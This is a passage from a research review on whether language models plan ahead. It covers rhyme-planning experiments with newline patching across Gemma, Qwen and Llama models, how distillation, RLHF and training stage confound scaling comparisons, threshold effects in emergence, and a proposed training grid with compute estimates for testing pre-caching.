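Replacing every layer's state at the last word has almost the same effect as changing the word in the prompt. The first column of percentages therefore mostly measures how well each model rhymes, which explains why it rises steadily in Qwen-3. Only the newline column tests whether the model stored the rhyme after reading it, and only Gemma 3 27B scores more than a few percent in that column.

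When the researchers patched that model one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62. Above that, the last word's influence dropped sharply and the newline's rose, peaking at 0.63 at layer 33 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). In Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the newline had almost no influence at any layer. Steering vectors, calculated from many more prompts, gave the same result for these three large models.

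Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying in Gemma 3 27B. To isolate their effect, the researchers ran the original prompt with a new state at the last word and recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline. They then reran the original prompt, changing only those outputs to the recorded ones. The second line took the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the peak effect of replacing the whole state at one layer. The share is uncertain because the test used only five prompt pairs, but randomly chosen heads had no effect.

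These experiments show that Gemma 3 27B uses a stored rhyme, but not that it adapts the whole line to that rhyme. The prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", and the researchers scored only the rhyme at the end.

Gemma 3 27B doesn't depend on the newline either. In *What's the plan?*, the researchers blocked its attention to the newline, the last word of the first line, or both while it wrote the second line. It still rhymed and planned well when they blocked only one, and failed only when they blocked both. The newline seems to be an additional route for information about the rhyme.

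### A stress test on small models

In September 2026, Jacopin published the most thorough attempt to find Claude's newline effect in small models. It covers seven combinations of model, rhyme and cross-layer transcoder (a transcoder whose features can affect several later layers). The four models are Qwen-3 0.6B and 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

In the first experiment, the prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and boosted one for a different word, at one position at a time. As in Claude, only one position had an effect, but here it was the final token of the prompt, or in one case the token before it, and never a newline. Random features also had most of their influence there, so the position shows where the next word is easiest to change, not where the model chooses its rhyme. The intervention changed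 the written text in only two of the seven combinations.

A model that is about to write the last word of a line has nothing left to plan, so Jacopin ended the prompt at a newline, steered the model there and let it write the whole last line. This produced 8,640 lines across all conditions. Steering at the newline changed the next word but not the rhyme. When the boosted word was "around", 703 of 720 lines in one version of the experiment on Gemma 2 2B began with it. A typical one was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends with the poem's original rhyme.

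These counts also show that a boosted word can pass a rhyme test simply because the model keeps repeating it, a flaw that could affect other steering experiments. The number of lines that ended in the new rhyme family rose from 21 to 38, but when Jacopin left out every line that contained "around", the number instead fell from 17 to zero.

The choice of features could also explain the failure. Anthropic found Claude's planning features by working backwards from the word Claude wrote. Jacopin instead searched for features that directly promote a rhyming word, and such features would tend to make the model write the word immediately. The last experiment avoids this problem because it uses no features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word before the newline, and replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire hidden state at the newline with the one from the other poem. The rhyme switched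 in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without any intervention, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two hidden states were measurably different, so the newline did contain information about the previous word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

Jacopin concludes that small models probably choose the rhyme when they reach it, but he treats this as an inference from a null result, not as proof. He does not dispute that Claude has a planning mechanism, and presents his result as a limit on which models share it. Planning may start above 2.6 billion parameters, the size of the largest model he tested. Within his range, the relative effect of steering did not rise with size, since it was larger in Qwen-3 0.6B than in Qwen-3 1.7B. But both effects were tiny, and the difference may come from the quality of the transcoders.

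### Why the tests disagree about the same model

Laid side by side, the studies agree about rhyming ability and disagree about what lies behind it:

| Study | Models | Increased with size | Did not clearly increase with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Rhyming, switching to a new rhyme, adapted phrases in prose | How well the line suits a new rhyme |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Rhyming, regeneration of the rhyme | Steering at the newline, how early the line changes |
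| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Probe results at the newline | Patching at the newline |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | None of the effects tested | Steering at the newline |

Three of the studies test Qwen-3 14B. It passes the regeneration test, shows little backward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's measure, and almost never changes its rhyme when researchers patch the newline. These results are compatible if, late in the second line, the model attends to the first line's last word and then prepares the final phrase. This would make the missing word easier to guess, which is enough to pass the regeneration test. Most of the line would be unaffected, and the model would not need to store anything at the newline.

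The regeneration test is also the more sensitive of the two tests of the second line. The model has only the second line to guide it, so even a slight preference for the rhyme shows up. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and continued to steer, and these stronger signals could mask a similar preference.

Steering strength is also hard to compare across models. Jacopin found that steering vectors of the kind used in *What's the plan?* were roughly ten times as large in Gemma 2 2B as in Llama 3.2 3B, so the same multiplier could change the hidden states by very different amounts. But hidden states also differ in size between model families, so a larger vector doesn't necessarily cause a larger change relative to the hidden state. Jacopin's replication also steered at a fixed layer about 80% of the way up, while *What's the plan?* used the best layer for each model, which was usually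 a low one when steering at the last word.

### Why size alone does not predict the newline effect

Size alone does not determine whether a model stores the rhyme at the newline. Gemma 2 9B is the smallest model that does, while Gemma 3 12B, Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B do not, even though the Llama model has almost eight times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B. Within Gemma 3, patching at the newline has no effect at 12 billion parameters and a large effect at 27 billion, but one positive result in the family is not enough to tell whether this is a size threshold or a peculiarity of one training run.

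Differences in tokenization might contribute. Qwen-3 and Llama 3 treat a comma and the newline after it as one token, while Gemma 3 treats them as two. But tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma 3 models tokenize text the same way as the largest one, yet show no newline effect.

A model may also plan without showing a newline effect. Llama 3.1 70B can access the first line's last word at any point in the second line, so it could choose words that lead to a rhyme without first copying the sound elsewhere. The newline tests show where a model stores the rhyme, but researchers have to examine the words between the newline and the final word to find out whether the rhyme shapes the line. Tests of those words do show some increase in this effect with model size.

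Part of that increase may reflect better rhyming. Preparing a rhyme is of little use to a model that seldom rhymes, and *What's the plan?* reports that all its measures of planning correlate with rhyming ability. Among outputs that rhymed reliably, the measures agreed less closely with each other, and acting on the rhyme earlier did not necessarily improve the result. Some models, for example, wrote the rhyming word before the line had reached a natural end.

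The newline effect may nevertheless be a case of pre-caching. The sound of the last word seems to help little in predicting the first word of the next line, but it helps several words later. In Gemma 3 27B, the losses on those later words may therefore have trained the five heads to copy it. Nobody has traced which losses trained those heads, and circuit sharing remains possible if the same heads help predict the next token in other kinds of text.

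Gemma 3 27B is the closest open match to Claude 3.5 Haiku so far, because its newline controls the rhyme. Jacopin asks for the smallest model that reproduces the whole result, which requires features at the newline that represent specific words and also shape the line that follows. Finding that model would not show how much further the ability grows between it and Claude, because Anthropic has not published Claude's size.

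## Separating model size from data and training method

Gemma 3 27B stores a rhyme at the newline and Gemma 3 12B does not, so a finding about lookahead may not hold even for the next size in the same family. Some mechanisms carry over better. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B resemble those in Claude, a much larger model. To justify extending a trend from small models to large ones, researchers would need models that differ only in size and a measure that doesn't turn gradual change into a jump. Ideally, they would also predict the largest model's result from the smaller ones before training it. The Pythia models come close to differing only in size, because EleutherAI trained them on the same text in the same order. But most causal tests of planning used other families, in which more than size changes.

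### What else changes between sizes

Much of the causal evidence comes from Qwen-3. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained every size on about 36 trillion tokens, but the models differ in several ways besides size.

| Parameters | Layers | Attention heads | Training tokens per parameter | Main method of final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28 | 16 | 60,000 | Distillation |
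| 1.7 billion | 28 | 16 | 21,000 | Distillation |
| 4 billion | 36 | 32 | 9,000 | Distillation |
| 8 billion | 36 | 32 | 4,500 | Distillation |
| 14 billion | 40 | 40 | 2,600 | Distillation |
| 32 billion | 64 | 64 | 1,100 | Reinforcement learning |

The smallest model had over 50 times as much text per parameter as the largest, so a shortage of text can't easily explain why it never chose "an". Extra layers don't seem essential for improvement, because recall of "an" rose between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which both have 36 layers. But the 8-billion-parameter model also has separate input and output vectors for each token, whereas the three smaller models use one set for both.

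Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The Qwen team first trained the students on the teachers' responses. The students then generated their own responses and were trained to match the probabilities that a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters gave to each possible next token. If the teacher gives "an" a high probability before "accountant", the student learns to do the same directly from the teacher, even if it would not have learned this from text. Distillation could therefore hide some of the effect of model size.

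The final training can't explain why recall of "an" rises with size, because the base versions, which Qwen released without that training, show the same rise. Researchers also can't correct for distillation just by knowing the teacher's size. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which covers distillation during pretraining, found that larger teachers did not always produce better students. In one test with 300 billion training tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters was more effective than one with 8 billion.

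Comparisons between families are even harder. The Qwen team reports that Qwen-3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters perform about as well as Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion. Qwen-3 used twice as many training tokens and a different mixture of text. These and other changes had about the same effect as doubling model size, so ranking models from several families by parameter count could easily misrank their ability.

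### Evidence on data and training stage

Nobody appears to have measured lookahead on ordinary text while varying only the amount of training data. The closest evidence comes from the path-star task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did. Other researchers generated new graphs for every batch and reported better results for two rival training methods than the paper found, a difference it attributes to the data. A model's apparent ability to look ahead can therefore depend on how many different examples it has seen. But this is a comparison between papers on an artificial task, and it concerns the variety of the data as much as the amount.

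Training stage is easier to study because the developers of Pythia and OLMo released checkpoints, copies of each model saved at many points during training. No published study seems to have used them to track how lookahead changes. In Rofin and colleagues' tiny story models, pre-caching began to shape one feature only partway through training, so training stage probably matters.

Such a study could follow *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), which uses probes to test whether the correct next token is readable before the model can produce it. It covers 154 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M and 72 checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B. Researchers could change the target to a later token, but they would need more data. Each task has only 200 examples, of which 40 are for testing, so one test example changes the accuracy by 2.5 points.

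A study that looked only at the model's output could also misjudge when a model learns something. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the readout, the final step that converts a hidden state into scores for each token. Early in training, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". But when they applied the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state, the scores favoured "are". The hidden state therefore already contained the right information, which the early readout did not express.

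He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Faster learning closed the gap between hidden state and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. A model might therefore represent "accountant" well before it learns to write "an", so a checkpoint study of lookahead should track both the representation and the output.

### The effect of post-training at a fixed size

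In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with a version further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. They trained linear probes on layer 28 of 32 to predict tokens one to three places beyond the next token. On text that each model generated itself, the probes predicted the RLHF model's future tokens more accurately than the base model's.

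Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF models follow implicit blueprints. When they sampled 100 responses to the same prompt, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in 60 of them on average. But repeated phrases do not show that the model chose them in advance, since it could make the same local choices each time.

The RLHF model's text is also easier to predict. On its own text, the RLHF model gave the most likely next token an average probability close to 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base model. Li and colleagues also found that the base model's hidden states predicted the RLHF model's future tokens better than the RLHF model's hidden states predicted the base model's. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the text rather than from how far each model looks ahead.

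Czinczoll and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared training objectives. They probed every model at the same positions in the same web text, using up to 2 million positions for each distance. They also kept this text out of every model's training data. Models of the same size still gave different results depending on whether they had been trained to predict one token or several. A comparison across sizes would need to hold both the text and the training objective fixed.

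### Training a model on its own output

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the incentive to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before predicting "accountant". They therefore expect on-policy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for text it has written itself, to encourage planning more.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested the first part of this argument on path-star graphs. They trained models to predict the whole path without seeing the correct earlier nodes, which made the shortcut impossible. The models could then learn the first step. This supports the idea that supplying correct tokens can prevent a model from learning to look ahead, but these models did not train on their own output.

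Tests of reinforcement learning on the same task are less encouraging. *Q♯* (2025) starts with models that have already learned the shortcut and applies REINFORCE, which raises the probability of answers that earn a reward. Afterward, the models chose the correct arm no more often than chance. *PITA* (2025) reports the same failure. In both papers, value-based methods, which learn to estimate the eventual reward for each possible next token, did much better. But these methods use those estimates to guide the original model's choices, so their success does not show that the original model learned to plan.

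This failure may not apply to choosing "an" before "accountant". REINFORCE can strengthen only what a model sometimes does for the right reason, and on star graphs the models had just been guessing. Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already have features that link the noun to the article, so a stronger incentive would have existing features to strengthen.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives a different reason why on-policy training might help. Its theoretical analysis finds that reinforcement learning beats supervised training mainly because the model explores new paths. If so, the benefit comes from the extra examples, and the model need not learn to avoid choices that cause problems later.

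The Qwen-3 models provide a rough test on language. During one phase of distillation, the models trained on their own responses, yet the finished models chose "an" slightly less often than the base versions. The loss in that phase, though, compared the student with its teacher one token at a time, so it probably added no penalty for an article that led to a worse noun. The 32-billion-parameter model did undergo reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code at first, and it still did not store rhymes at the newline. Neither result rules out an effect from rewards that depend on choosing the right article or rhyme.

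A direct test would train two copies of one model. It would reward the first copy for its own correct answers to prompts like the accountant one, and train the second on those same answers with ordinary next-token prediction. Both copies would have learned from the same successful text, so if the first then chose "an" more often and relied more on its noun features, a likely cause would be the consequences of its own mistakes.

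### How gradual improvement can look like a threshold

Recall of "an" is a pass-or-fail measure, because a model passes only if it ranks "an" above "a". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a measure as

A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is a score that can change smoothly, τ is the pass mark and A is the share of cases that pass. For the articles, let Z be the score of "an" minus the score of "a", so that τ is zero. Suppose that the average of Z rises by 1 with each larger model, and that Z varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. These made-up models would give the following results:

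| Model | Average of Z | Probability of "an" at the average Z | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| B | −2 | 12% | 2% |
| C | −1 | 27% | 16% |
| D | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| E | 1 | 73% | 84% |

The probability column counts only the two articles. Z changes by the same amount from each model to the next, but models A and B would seem unable to do the task, while model E would seem to have mastered it. The Qwen-3 results look much like this. Counting active planning features has the same problem, because a transcoder feature also has to pass a threshold to count as active.

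Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected to claims that abilities emerge suddenly in large models. They found mostly smooth trends when they replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

Some jumps, however, still appear when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates saved checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests. Even the probability of the correct answer stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then began to rise. Comparing models of different sizes at equal loss could therefore show whether lookahead depends on size itself or on how well a model predicts text.

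Chance can also produce a sudden jump in ability as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained with different random seeds can fall into two clusters, one that learns a skill and one that doesn't, even on a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case where the chance of success rose smoothly with size while the most common result changed abruptly.

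This matters for the newline effect because each Gemma 3 model is a single training run. If the chance of learning the effect were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% at the four sizes, there would be a 20% chance that only the largest model learned it. That result would look like a threshold at 27 billion parameters, even though the chance rises steadily with size.

### An experiment that could settle the question for pre-caching

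The best test would be to repeat Wu and colleagues' comparison of myopic and vanilla models with every model trained from random weights. A grid of three sizes and three amounts of text would separate the effects of parameters and data. A common rule puts the cost of training at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. Fine-tuning the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 640 million tokens therefore took about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training a model of that size from scratch on 56 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, would take about 9.4 × 10²⁰, nearly 90 times as many. The costs per model across the grid would be:

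| Parameters | 3.5 billion tokens | 14 billion tokens | 56 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 700 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2.8 billion | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 9.4 × 10²⁰ |

Each column of the grid holds the amount of training text fixed. The diagonal from top left to bottom right keeps the amount of text at 20 tokens per parameter, and the other diagonal holds training compute fixed. Researchers could therefore see whether their answer depends on how they define "the same training".

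The two models in each pair would start with the same weights and see the same text in the same order. With three seeds, this makes 54 runs. A model without context in each cell of the grid would add nine more and allow researchers to calculate

share = (myopic loss − vanilla loss) / (no-context loss − vanilla loss)

The measure here is the share of the benefit of context that a model loses under myopic training, which is about 6% for GPT-2 small. Researchers should use texts of 2,048 tokens and report losses separately for early and late positions and for stories, web pages and code.

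Researchers would train all the main myopic models with the gradient cut before the keys and values, as in Wu and colleagues' work. Nine extra runs at the smallest size could test cutting it after them, as Rofin and colleagues describe. Another 12 runs at 700 million parameters and 14 billion tokens could compare a deeper, narrower design with a shallower, wider one, since extra layers may reduce the need to prepare early. Researchers would also have to tune the learning rate separately for each kind of training, because a rate that suited only vanilla models would widen the gap.

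The 84 runs would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of the same rule's estimate for pretraining the smallest Qwen-3 model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for one Nvidia H100 chip, they would take about 8,500 chip-hours, or under six days on 64 chips. The actual computation might be twice as high, because the rule omits some of the operations in attention and myopic attention needs extra keys and values. Extending the grid to 11.2 billion parameters and 224 billion tokens would more than double the total, since one model of that size would take more computation than all 84 runs together.

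Three seeds should be enough to detect a modest trend. If the gap varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, a difference of 0.01 between two sizes would be more than twice its standard error. Researchers should decide before training how large a change would count as growth, and could then interpret the results as follows:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The gap and the share both rise with size, and longer training does not remove the rise | Pre-caching grows with scale |
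| The gap rises but the share stays flat | Larger models gain more from context, but preparation accounts for the same part of the gain |
| Neither rises, and the uncertainty is small enough to exclude a meaningful increase | Pre-caching does not grow over this range |
| The share rises on code or web pages but not on stories | Growth depends on the kind of text |
| The gap rises only in the shorter runs | Larger myopic models mainly learn more slowly |

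If the share rose along the diagonal with 20 tokens per parameter but stayed flat within each column, the extra text would be a more likely cause than the extra parameters. A rise within each column with little change from left to right would be the clearest sign that model size itself increases pre-caching.
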